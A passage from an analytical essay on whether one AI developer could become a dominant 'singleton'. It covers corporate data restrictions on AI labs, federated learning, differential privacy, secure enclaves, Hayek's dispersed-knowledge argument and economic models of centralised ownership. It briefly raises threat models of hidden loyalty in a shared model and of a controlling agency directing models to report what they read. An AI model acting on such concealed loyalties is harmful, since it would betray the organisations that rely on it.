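| Palantir | Left Fable out of the software it sells until Anthropic makes zero retention binding, but kept offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| Nvidia | Uses Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and its own Nemotron models for tasks such as tracking its supply chain |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor | Barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for its own cybersecurity products |
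| Northrop Grumman, a weapons maker | Runs open-weight models on servers with no outside connection |
| Novo Nordisk, a drug company | Uses Claude for some tasks, but never with proprietary data |
| A large US utility | Cancelled a test of whether Fable could run its core power infrastructure |

All these accounts come from one article that relied on people familiar with the matter, so they do not confirm each other. Palantir, Nvidia, Booz Allen and both labs did not immediately respond to Reuters, which reported only that the companies "could" restrict or stop their use. Some of the companies also have products to promote. Still, the reported responses fit the incentives well, and nobody in the table gave up AI. Palantir moved its customers towards another closed model, while Northrop Grumman and Nvidia relied on models they could run themselves.

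The utility and Palantir wanted a promise of zero retention that Anthropic could not take back. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for a limited time, but *Covered Models* says Anthropic may modify or withdraw this arrangement. That risk is small for a company that writes marketing copy, but a utility that had rebuilt its control room around Fable would be in a much worse position if the terms changed.

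Anthropic's long-term answer was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced on 1 September, which lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). An early version followed in November. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored logs for signs of an attack. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the conversation that triggered the alert.

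Customers got much of what they wanted from the leading developer in less than six months, partly because OpenAI was offering it. That is good evidence that buyers can keep their data out of a supplier's hands. But the settlement also removed an obstacle to using Claude. The security chief of Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design the system, said it would let his teams put frontier models to work. If every large bank now runs Claude under its own keys, the banks' data is more scattered than it would have been under the June policy, but they may depend more on one supplier.

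### Refusing to share know-how

Companies can keep their prompts private, and in late 2026 some also declined when AI labs asked them to share their expertise. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reported on 1 December that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from industries such as finance, biotechnology and energy to build superhuman AI in those fields. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reported that a major American financial firm, a large utility and a business software company had each turned down requests.

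Anthropic had offered to work with the financial firm for free on AI agents that would use the firm's data. The firm refused because it feared Anthropic might later use what it learned to compete with the firm. This detail comes from a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *「AI企業にデータを渡せば、将来の敵になる」 金融・製薬がAnthropicを拒否した理由*. Its headline says that drug companies also refused, but its text says only that they had become wary, and PYMNTS lists no drug companies among those that refused.

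Drug companies do share data when the terms suit them. *Pharma pools structural data to boost power of AI in drug discovery* (Moran, 2025) reports that several had let a shared model train on their proprietary data about molecular structures. BioSpace reports that the drugmaker Lilly lets other companies train models on what it calls "decades of Lilly's proprietary research data" through its TuneLab platform. These companies know what they will get in return, and they deal mostly with firms like themselves rather than with a lab that might enter every industry at once.

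Frawley describes an older version of the same bargain. In the 1990s, catalogue retailers combined their sales records in cooperatives that helped each member find new customers. A retailer that stopped contributing lost that help, and no member could see a rival's customer file. The software company HubSpot did not follow this model when it announced that it would pool business contact data from all its customers' accounts unless they opted out. It dropped the plan within days. HubSpot had promised not to share core customer records, so privacy was only part of the problem. Users objected that competitors would benefit from the years they had spent cleaning up their contact lists, and that nobody had said what they would get in return.

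The companies may therefore have refused more because the offers were too low than on principle. Anthropic offered the financial firm free development work, and another firm might accept that, or money, a share of the profits or a promise that the lab will stay out of its business. According to PYMNTS, the labs are also looking for ways to get industry expertise without asking companies for their data. For example, they can pay experienced bankers and engineers to write practice problems. This would give a lab much of what those people can explain, but not the records their employers keep.

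### Which protections spread control?

Customers have several ways to protect their data, and they differ in how much power they leave with the supplier.

| Protection | Who holds the stored data | Whose model does the work | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Nobody | The supplier's | Yes |
| Customer-held logs | The customer | The supplier's | Yes |
| Closed model in an isolated cloud | The customer or its cloud company | The supplier's | Usually |
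| Open-weight model on the customer's servers | The customer | Any model the customer downloads | No |
| Model trained by the customer's own country | The customer or a domestic host | The country's | Not from abroad |

The arrangements in the top three rows spread data out but don't change who controls the model. Suppose every company used Fable with perfect zero retention. Anthropic would learn nothing from them, but it could still decide what the next version would do, raise prices or cut customers off. Any flaw or hidden loyalty in the model would also be present in every company. Microsoft offers isolated clouds that run models on private servers and send nothing to an outside lab. These are expensive, and they help Microsoft as much as they help variety, because customers come to depend on a cloud company instead of a lab.

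The American military shows that secrecy alone does little to spread control. Few organisations guard data more closely, but in February 2026 Claude was the only model available in its classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon then quarrelled with Anthropic over how it could use the model. Anthropic was particularly concerned about domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and officials threatened to cut the company off.

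PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks, saying that they would prevent "AI vendor lock". The Next Web lists some of the seven as suppliers of things other than models, with Nvidia providing chips, and Microsoft and Amazon providing cloud infrastructure. Even so, the Pentagon went from one model to several in under three months. It did so because it feared depending on a single supplier, not to protect its secrets, which had been equally well guarded when it had only one.

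Running an open-weight model on one's own servers both protects data and spreads control. But the best open models trail the best closed ones by several months, and a large one needs many specialised chips. Companies therefore tend to keep such models for their most sensitive work and buy closed models for the rest, as Nvidia does with Nemotron and Fable. This split offers useful protection even if open models handle only a small share of all work, because they handle the tasks where a hostile supplier could do the most harm.

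Governments also have reason to want their own systems because access to foreign ones can be cut off. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the United States barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users (新田 and 田邉, 2026, *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか*). Washington reversed the ban after 18 days. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI customers still fear a U.S. kill switch* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg column, says that the deal's terms stayed mostly secret and business customers still feared another cut-off. The research firm Gartner (2026) told companies and states to develop "sovereign AI strategies" that go beyond building data centres.

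A sovereign AI project can keep data under national control and still depend on a foreign developer. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, which would offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through a cloud that SAP's subsidiary runs in Germany. Germany would depend on OpenAI, an American company, for each new model. In the same month, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model that they had trained on a Swiss supercomputer. Apertus also keeps data under national control, and Switzerland could keep using and improving it whatever foreign companies did. A country that wants to be able to resist a singleton needs something more like the Swiss arrangement, but with a far more capable model.

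### How much would pooled data help a leader?

Confidentiality can prevent pooled learning without preventing everyone from using the same model. How much it slows a leader depends on how useful pooled learning is. It is of very little use if Goldstein and Salib are right that reinforcement learning has made user data nearly irrelevant. Anthropic's record gives them some support, since the company reached the top of Epoch AI's index while saying that it does not train on business customers' data by default. But the labs offer free development work in exchange for data, which they would hardly do if they considered it worthless. The data is probably most useful for specialised jobs, which general benchmarks barely cover.

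Even where data matters, a leader may not need everyone's. Suppose that a model's error rate falls as it sees data from more firms:

error = A / n^α

Here n is the number of firms that contribute equal amounts of similar data, A is a constant, and α measures how much extra data helps. In the best-known scaling law for language models, from 2020, α was about 0.1 for data. The table shows how much higher the error is than it would be if all 1,000 firms contributed.

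| Firms that contribute | Error if α = 0.1 | Error if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 7.94 |

With α at 0.1, the error is only 7% higher than with the full pool when half the firms refuse to share their data, and 26% higher when nine in ten refuse. A supplier could thus do fairly well with a willing minority. A firm that trains only on its own data does worse, with twice the error of the full pool.

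This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the firms' data is similar. An AI would learn little about running a power grid from the data of a thousand retailers, so it matters how many utilities contribute, and utilities are fewer and more cautious than retailers. But an AI might learn the basics of the job from one cooperative utility. Neighbouring utilities that refused to share their data would then protect only what is peculiar to their own grids.

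Pooling would matter much more if AIs learned on the job. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before they release it, so a copy that works at a bank for a year may accumulate notes but doesn't otherwise become more skilled. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in 2025 that this is a main reason why AI cannot yet replace most office workers. If labs solved the problem, he added, copies of one model could work in every occupation at once and combine what they learned, and the result might amount to a superintelligence without any further improvement in algorithms. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that people pass on knowledge slowly, through words, while identical copies of a model can share it directly by exchanging changes to their weights.

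To merge what the copies learn, the supplier can collect transcripts of all their work and train one model on them, which requires it to see the customers' data. Each copy can instead adjust its own weights as it works and send back only the changes, which the supplier averages. Or the copies can write down lessons for other copies to read. If 100,000 copies each worked for a year and the merging lost nothing, the combined model would have 100,000 years of experience, compared with 50 years for a firm that kept its 50 copies to itself.

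Merging what separate copies have learned into one model would lose some of it. If one bank's AI learns to approve loans that another bank's AI learns to reject, averaging the two could produce a model that suits neither. Patel has since written that he expects labs to solve on-the-job learning gradually, with rivals close behind, so the first lab to make progress would not pull far ahead. He notes that earlier feedback loops did little to reduce competition between labs. His expectation is reasonable if several suppliers have large numbers of copies at work, but less so if one supplier already has most of the market when on-the-job learning begins to work, since that supplier would gather experience faster than anyone else.

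Confidentiality would then matter a great deal, because customers could forbid the merging. Each company's AI would get better at that company's work and less like the others, even if they all started as copies of the same model. Thinking Machines wants to sell AI of this kind. But customers would also be under pressure to allow merging. Suppose a merged AI gives a bank a $100 million advantage over rivals without one, and the supplier provides it only to banks that contribute their know-how, which costs each of them $30 million in lost secrets. A bank that joins alone gains $70 million. If all its rivals join too, the advantages cancel out and each bank is $30 million worse off than if none had joined. A bank that stays out while the others join loses $100 million, so every bank does better by joining, whatever the others do.

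Something like this pressure already exists. Will Wilson, the head of the software company Antithesis, told Semafor that companies have to use the labs' products to stay competitive, even though it means sending the labs their intellectual property. He added that he himself was not scared of Anthropic. But a trading firm whose whole business is a secret method would refuse to share it, because it would lose more than $100 million by doing so. Banks could also agree to stay out together or, as the drug companies have, set up their own cooperative. However, if customers protect their data mainly because sharing it brings them little, their resistance may weaken just as pooled learning becomes powerful.

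### Learning without seeing the data

Suppliers could also remove some of the customers' objections with technology. In federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, the data stays where it is and the model travels. A central server sends the current model to every participant. Each one trains the model on its own data and returns the changed weights, and the server averages them:

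new weights = Σ (n_i / n) × w_i

Here w_i stands for the weights from participant i, n_i for the amount of data it used, and n for the total. The server then sends out the new model and repeats the process. Google used this method to improve word suggestions on phone keyboards without collecting what people typed. In MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies trained shared models on their private laboratory results. The shared models were modestly better than the companies' own at predicting how molecules would behave.

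The weights that a participant sends back can still give away its data. Researchers have reconstructed training images and sentences from such updates. One defence is secure aggregation, in which participants scramble their updates so that the server can read only the total. Another is differential privacy, which limits how far any one participant can affect the result and adds random noise. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two collections of data D and D′ that differ only in one participant's contribution, and any set S of possible results,

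P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

With ε = 1, differential privacy ensures that no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely because a given company took part. This guarantee is so strong that a model trained this way can learn almost nothing of a trick that only one company knows, since learning it would make the model depend heavily on that company's contribution. The model can still learn what many participants have in common. A supplier could use differential privacy to learn how banks in general assess loans, but not how the best bank does it better than the rest.

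Model size is another difficulty. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at two bytes each, and every participant would have to train the model on its own chips. Sending small add-on sets of weights instead of the full model reduces the traffic. But participants would still need a copy of the model to train, and a developer that keeps its weights secret will not want to give them to hundreds of customers.

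Confidential computing addresses this problem. Some chips can set up an enclave, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed statement of which program is running inside. The customer uses this statement to confirm that the program will not keep or send out the customer's data, and only then provides the key to decrypt it. The supplier can put its secret weights in the same enclave, so neither side has to reveal its data or weights to the other. According to Metz, OpenAI is testing what it calls private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them.

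An enclave is only as trustworthy as the chip and whoever has access to it. In 2025, university researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which the cloud company hosting a customer's enclave has. Customers also have to understand the program they approve, which is hard when it trains a huge model. And if the enclave's output is a better shared model, the customer's knowledge is still shared through the weights, unless the program also uses something like differential privacy.

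None of these methods answers the objection that HubSpot's customers raised. A supplier can use them to assure a bank that nobody will read its files, but not that the resulting model won't help competitors, or the supplier itself, do what the bank does. A supplier that wanted the bank's know-how would also have to agree with the bank on who may use the model and who profits from it.

### Encryption and central control

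Bostrom suggested that cryptography could hamper a centralised singleton, and the banks' arrangement with Anthropic is a small example of how. A supplier without the keys cannot read the stored logs, however intelligent its models are. Similarly, an authority that cannot read people's messages to each other will find it harder to notice a conspiracy against it.

AI weakens this protection, because encryption guards a message only on its way between the people who can read it. If a ministry encrypts its plans and then asks an AI to improve them, the AI has to work with the readable text. An agency that controlled the models inside most ministries and companies could instruct them to report what they read, or to act on it, without breaking any encryption. A customer that runs an open-weight model on an isolated server is much safer, since even a compromised model could not send out what it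 read.

The encryption itself may also be less secure than it seemed. *Por qué Wall Street no parece preocuparse por los llamados a frenar*, by Sorkin, Warner and colleagues, reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic disclosed research indicating that its AI tools, combined with quantum computers that do not yet exist, could eventually break some next-generation encryption. Anthropic said this had no apparent consequences for the security systems now in use, and it published the work, so the designers of those systems can respond. A laboratory that aimed at control would have kept the discovery secret and used it to read its rivals' secrets.

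A government can get around encryption more simply by ordering companies to hand over their keys. Customers can bargain with Anthropic because it needs their money and they can switch to OpenAI, but they have no such leverage over a state that can fine or imprison them. A state that forced its banks, hospitals and utilities to contribute data to one national model could pool more than any supplier has collected by asking.

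## Is useful knowledge too scattered for one AI to command?

A state that made every bank, hospital and utility hand over its records would still not know everything their employees know. Some of that knowledge is not in any record, and some is out of date within hours. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority could gather it all, and that market economies work because nobody needs to. If his argument applies to machines, an AI that tried to run the whole economy would run it badly, and its owner would find it harder to outcompete many separate firms that each use what their own people know.

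### Hayek's argument

Hayek was answering economists who believed that a planning board could manage an economy efficiently. He granted that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind knew everyone's preferences, every resource and every method of production. But this knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people.

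Hayek was concerned with knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, not scientific knowledge, which a panel of well-chosen experts might master. A shipper makes a living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty. An estate agent knows of opportunities that soon pass. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Hayek thought knowing such facts was as useful to society as knowing better techniques.

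These people cannot simply report what they know to a central office. Conditions change daily, and a business keeps its costs down by constantly making small adjustments, such as turning to another supplier as soon as one fails to deliver. The office would also have to receive the facts as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter for the decision. A table might show that a region has 400 idle lorries, but not which of them has a working refrigerator and a driver who can leave tonight.

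Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions. But that person also needs to know how the rest of the economy is changing, and prices provide a summary. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, so manufacturers use less of it, and some switch to other metals, whose prices rise in turn. Very few of them need to know that a mine has closed. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. Central planning would require millions of people to send detailed knowledge to one place, whereas in a market each of them combines a few prices with what they already know.

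The philosopher Michael Polanyi described another obstacle in the 1960s, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" (infed, *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). He called knowledge that we cannot put into words "tacit knowledge". *Tacit knowledge* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but could not describe the friend's features well enough for a stranger to do the same.

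Hayek's shipper could phone a planning office about a half-empty steamer, which would help if the office could act before it sailed, but someone with tacit knowledge could not pass it on even with enough time and the will to do so. Machine learning does more to overcome this second obstacle, Polanyi's, than Hayek's. Software learned to recognise faces from millions of photographs without anybody stating the rules. But it cannot learn from old shipping records that a steamer has room this morning unless a person or a sensor reports it.

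### Could a powerful enough computer plan an economy?

Hayek's paper was part of the long-running socialist calculation debate. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of the means of production, things like machines would have no genuine market prices, so planners could not allocate them efficiently. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would raise a price when demand exceeded supply and lower it when supply exceeded demand, until the two matched.

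Thirty years later, Lange thought computers had made even this unnecessary. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he proposed solving the economy's equations on an electronic computer, which he said would take less than a second. He called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age. But he admitted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that the market had a much broader capacity. If planners had lacked only processing power, half a century of faster chips would have removed most of the difficulty.

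Past attempts at central planning tell us little about how well modern AI could do it. The Soviet economy performed poorly, but its planners worked with paper and early computers. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to Soviet officials in 1962. They balked at the cost, which would exceed $1 trillion in today's money. Chile's socialist government began a smaller system that relied on telex machines in the early 1970s, but a coup ended it in 1973.

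In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, the philosopher Martinelli distinguishes two senses in which central planning may be impossible. It may be impossible in practice because nobody can collect and process enough information, which better technology might solve. Or it may be impossible for any central body, however good its technology. Hayek's words are compatible with both readings. He wrote in 1945 that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the solution that prices bring about, but he also insisted that assuming such a mind assumes the problem away.

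Those who take the stricter view argue that much economic knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Cosmos Institute, which trains philosophers to build technology, gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's surveys in the 1970s found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman in 1979 over his colleagues' objections. Nobody could have looked up the demand beforehand, because people came to want the Walkman partly by seeing it.

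This is a good argument against planning from a database, but a central AI could also experiment. It could put a thousand products on sale in a thousand towns and see which ones people bought. However, it would choose all the experiments itself. Sony's managers thought the Walkman was a bad idea, and if they had run every electronics company, perhaps nobody would have made one. The AI could deliberately back some ideas it expected to fail, but to do this as well as a market does, it would need something like independent entrepreneurs inside it, with their own hunches and budgets.

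Martinelli thinks AI could never supply them. He distinguishes agents that work out how to reach a given goal from "proactive" agents that set themselves new goals, and he places entrepreneurs in the second group. But AI systems had become more flexible by late 2026. In AISI's hacking test, people set the final goal, but the models formed their own hypotheses and built their own tools. This flexibility makes it risky to infer a permanent limit from what AI agents cannot do now.

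Cosmos Institute makes a similar claim about judgement. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She picks up on his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since past meetings, all at once. An AI trained on recordings would learn only from what somebody had decided to record. It would also have no reputation to lose in the town if it got the decision wrong.

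But a bank needs an AI that makes fewer bad loans, even if it doesn't experience the meeting as she does. Cosmos Institute mentions that Polanyi used driving as an example of skill that theory could not replace, and that cars now drive themselves. It replies that driving takes place in a constrained physical setting, whereas lending depends on people's intentions. That difference is real, but it gives no particular reason to expect progress to stop at driving. Cosmos Institute makes a stronger argument when it says that nobody has built a system that could replace prices, and that those who expect one have the burden of proof.

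### Thinking Machines and the hedge fund

In its July 2026 essay, Thinking Machines applied Hayek and Polanyi to the design of AI. A chef working on a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging a display keep learning from the results, and people in another kitchen or shop would learn different things. An AI trained in one place and then frozen would miss most of what they learn. The company therefore wants organisations to train a model's weights on their own knowledge and keep training them as that knowledge changes.

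The essay makes exceptions for chess and mathematics, where an AI can advance quickly without human help because people can state the goal precisely, the rules are the same everywhere, and no knowledge is hidden. These exceptions are important for a singleton because AI research and hacking resemble chess in some respects. A lab can run experiments on its own computers and measure whether a new model does better, and a hacking program either gets into the network or fails. The skills that could give a lab a decisive lead are therefore among those that least require a shopkeeper's kind of knowledge.

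The company plausibly claims that a lab with one model for everyone gains by absorbing its customers' differences. Once the shared model has learned how one law firm negotiates, it is worth more to other law firms, and the first firm has less reason to keep developing its own methods. But the lab gains only if customers give it their knowledge, and several refused to in 2026.

Thinking Machines has an obvious interest in this argument, because it benefits if customers believe that a model they have adapted themselves will beat the best general one. It earns its revenue from Tinker, a tool for customising models, according to *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026). Five days after the essay, it released an open-weight model called Inkling. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which it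 uses about 41 billion for any given task, and that the company admits it is not the strongest model available.

Bridgewater, a hedge fund and Tinker customer, has tested that belief. It wanted an AI to decide which documents its investors should read. The tasks included judging whether a news article mattered to an investment professional and finding where the boilerplate in an email began. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), written by Bridgewater researchers, reports the average accuracy on six such tasks.

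| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frontier models with a simple statement of each task | about 50% |
| Best frontier model tested | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, before training | 44.8% |
| The same model after training on Bridgewater's data | 84.7% |

The investors found the tasks trivial but could not fully explain how they did them. Their written instructions raised the frontier models' accuracy to the mid-70s, and automated attempts to improve the instructions did not raise it further. Bridgewater then trained Qwen on examples instead. It first bought labels from non-experts, but many of the labels were wrong. To save its investors' time, it trained a model on those labels and asked the investors to check only the examples where the model's answer differed from the label. The final model made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost about a fourteenth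 as much to run.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the comparison was not independent, since both companies have something to sell. The tasks were also narrow, and the frontier models Bridgewater named, such as GPT-5.4, were several releases old by December. Still, the result fits the claim that the best general models lacked knowledge that one firm had.

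The Bridgewater case fits much less well with the idea that such knowledge has to stay where it is. The investors could not write their judgement down, but they could label examples, which put that judgement in a file that anyone with access could copy. Bridgewater kept the file, but if it had given the corrected examples to a frontier lab, the lab could have trained its own model on them. Hayek's obstacle remained in a weaker form, because what counts as important news changes with the markets and the investors would have to keep supplying new examples.

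### When should headquarters take over?

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use the same observation against Hayek in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that powerful AI makes local knowledge easier to move and lets a central decision-maker use more of it at once. Daron Acemoglu had already raised the question in a 2023 article, *Would AI-Enabled Centralized Control Work?*, which they group with policy analyses in the same spirit as theirs. Their affiliations are also relevant, since the slides they showed at a workshop list Hitzig at OpenAI as well as Harvard (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson 2025).

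Their model is about who should own a business's assets. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. A manager can work to learn what the neighbourhood likes, and headquarters can work to improve the chain. No contract can specify all this work in advance, so people make the effort only if they expect to share in the gains. Ownership affects their share because an owner can keep using the café if the parties fall out.

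The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Each party receives the average of what it adds when the parties join the business one at a time, taken over every possible order. Three parties can join in six orders. A given manager joins last in two of them, second, right after headquarters, in one, and before headquarters in the other three. A manager who joins before headquarters can add only what he could produce alone, because in the model the two managers cannot team up without headquarters.

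The outcome then depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable a party's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of his effort's value that a manager could obtain without headquarters. If α is 0.2, a manager on his own gets a fifth of what the same effort would yield in partnership with headquarters.

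Let v be the value of a little extra effort when one manager and his café work with headquarters. The orders in which the manager joins last count the same whoever owns the cafés, so they drop out of the comparison. If the managers own the cafés, what remains of each manager's incentive is

v/6 + αv/2

If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager has nothing to use on his own, but his effort in partnership with headquarters is worth λ times as much. His incentive is

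λv/6

Central ownership gives him the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total under this condition. If α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6. If a manager could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

The model so far leaves out Hayek's problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add it by giving each manager local knowledge that his café is useless without. If the managers cannot transfer that knowledge, owning both cafés no longer helps headquarters when only one manager cooperates, because the other café cannot run. Headquarters therefore has the same incentive whether or not it owns the cafés, while the managers work harder if they own them. Local ownership is then better for all values of λ and α.

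AI can change this by making the knowledge transferable. Computers can read old paper records, learn workers' methods from transcripts and sensors, and find patterns that no person could. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that Walmart's central data systems may now hold more information about surplus stock than the shopkeeper Hayek had in mind. Once headquarters can own the knowledge together with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

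Headquarters also has to be able to use what it receives. With N managers, let K be the number of cafés whose information it can process in time. Assuming the managers are alike, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Take ten cafés and α = 0.2. The part in the second bracket comes to about 1.24, and everything else depends on K.

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Central ownership is better if λ exceeds |
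|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

A headquarters that can follow only two cafés would need coordination to make effort more than six times as valuable. If AI lets it follow all ten, coordination needs to make effort only about a quarter more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is quickly raising this capacity, K, because models can read hundreds of pages at once, look up facts in huge databases and work faster each year.

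These conditions are all sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership is better whenever λ is above the threshold, but it may also be better below it, for instance if headquarters' own effort matters far more than the managers'. So a λ of 5 with K at 2 does not prove that the managers should own the cafés.

The formula also compares only two extremes, in which either headquarters owns every café or each manager owns their own. Under central ownership, a café that headquarters cannot process loses even the ordinary benefit of working with headquarters. With K = 2, it would make more sense for the chain to keep two cafés and sell the other eight to their managers. If the model allowed this, central ownership would probably spread café by café as K rose, rather than all at once.

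### Forty years of evidence from shops

Retailers began moving decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system in the 1980s that relied on live forecasts of customer traffic to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to promote and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said the store manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its system was producing restocking orders for each shop. Central managers decided which products each shop would sell.

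American retail became more concentrated over the same period. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of the sector's sales and employment fell from about half to a third. The four largest retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and over 40% by 2025. Across the private sector, concentration rose much less, by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Other studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite found that firms that spent more on information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than in staff.

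These figures agree with the model, but they don't show that computers caused the change. Cheaper imports and better roads would also have helped large chains. Cookies and groceries are fairly standard products, so a till records much of what headquarters needs to know. This is less true of legal advice or surgery. Applying the model also requires some care about what counts as central. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list franchising among the centralised business models that have spread, but a franchisee who owns the café and its ovens has the local ownership that their model contrasts with central control.

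The most relevant fact for an AI singleton is how far this process had gone after about forty years. Walmart can track sales in all its stores, but it still has large competitors, which bought similar computers. The four largest retailers together still had less than half of sales.

There was less evidence about AI making the decisions itself. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its models make every key decision for a small shop, and the shop lost money after the model made some very bad choices. Models have improved greatly since then, so that experiment is weak evidence of what they can do now.

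### Forces that keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider several reasons why central control might not spread everywhere. AI systems learn common cases well but can fail on rare ones, such as the many diseases that experienced radiologists know but that barely appear in the data. People also have odd preferences that are hard to predict. Distance causes delay, which matters for a drone that has to react in milliseconds or a rover on Mars that would wait minutes for instructions. Contracts between machines would be incomplete, because nobody can list every situation in advance and the machines would create new ones. The law may also break up large companies, restrict the pooling of data or require a licensed person to make a decision.

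Not all of these exceptions would stop one agency from being in charge. A Mars rover steers by itself, but NASA still decides what it is for. A company can employ a radiologist for rare cases and still own the hospital. Laws are a more direct barrier, at least while a government is strong enough to enforce them against the company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, although they think local decisions may do better in turbulent periods.

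The economist Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. A franchise's headquarters has tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while much of what the local café does is already in a manual. If AI gives the café owner skills that only headquarters used to have, she may no longer need the chain. He also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. Platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers tools for payments and logistics, and leave the business decisions to them.

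Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge could move outwards, but they expect that where businesses depend heavily on each other, the gains from coordination will favour the centre. The two sides agree on the mechanism but disagree about whose knowledge is harder to replace, which probably varies by trade. For example, a restaurant might leave its chain while a power station becomes more closely tied to the grid.

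Goldfarb acknowledges that his case depends on small businesses being able to get good AI. The AI market of 2026 partly supports him, since several labs compete and firms can download models only months behind the best. But sellers who use Shopify depend on it, and if thousands of independent shops used one supplier's AI, that supplier would likewise have influence over them, even though they owned their own stock.

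### Why bigger firms do not amount to a singleton

Even if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, their model predicts larger firms, not a single ruler. It includes only one headquarters, so it cannot show whether one chain would take over all the others. Two chains with equally good AI might each absorb their local managers and then compete with each other. The result could be two large firms or fifty, depending on factors the model leaves out, such as the cost of entry and how customers choose.

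The model also assumes that coordination brings the same gain whichever assets a firm combines, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption. Two cafés in one town can share a bakery and a delivery van, but a café in Lisbon would gain little from coordinating with a steelworks in Ohio. Once a firm has combined the activities that depend on each other, further growth brings less benefit. A singleton would still have authority over both the café and the steelworks, but the model gives no economic reason for one company to own them both.

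If Walmart uses an Anthropic model to centralise its decisions, Walmart's head office gains the knowledge, but Anthropic may not. A few large companies with well-organised private data might be harder for an AI lab to dominate than thousands of small ones, since they can build their own models and demand better terms. They would be less of an obstacle if they all let the same supplier's AI run their head offices.

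Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do worry about political power. Large companies can lobby governments more effectively, and those that control AI systems can influence what people read. If AI lowers the return on education, people may study less and take less part in politics. They add that the outcome depends on whether institutions hold the powerful to account. These are reasons to expect bigger companies to have more influence over governments, which falls far short of escaping all government control. Goldfarb doubts that their model of a firm supports conclusions about socialism, and applying it to a singleton requires a further inference.

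### Could AI agents have local knowledge of their own?

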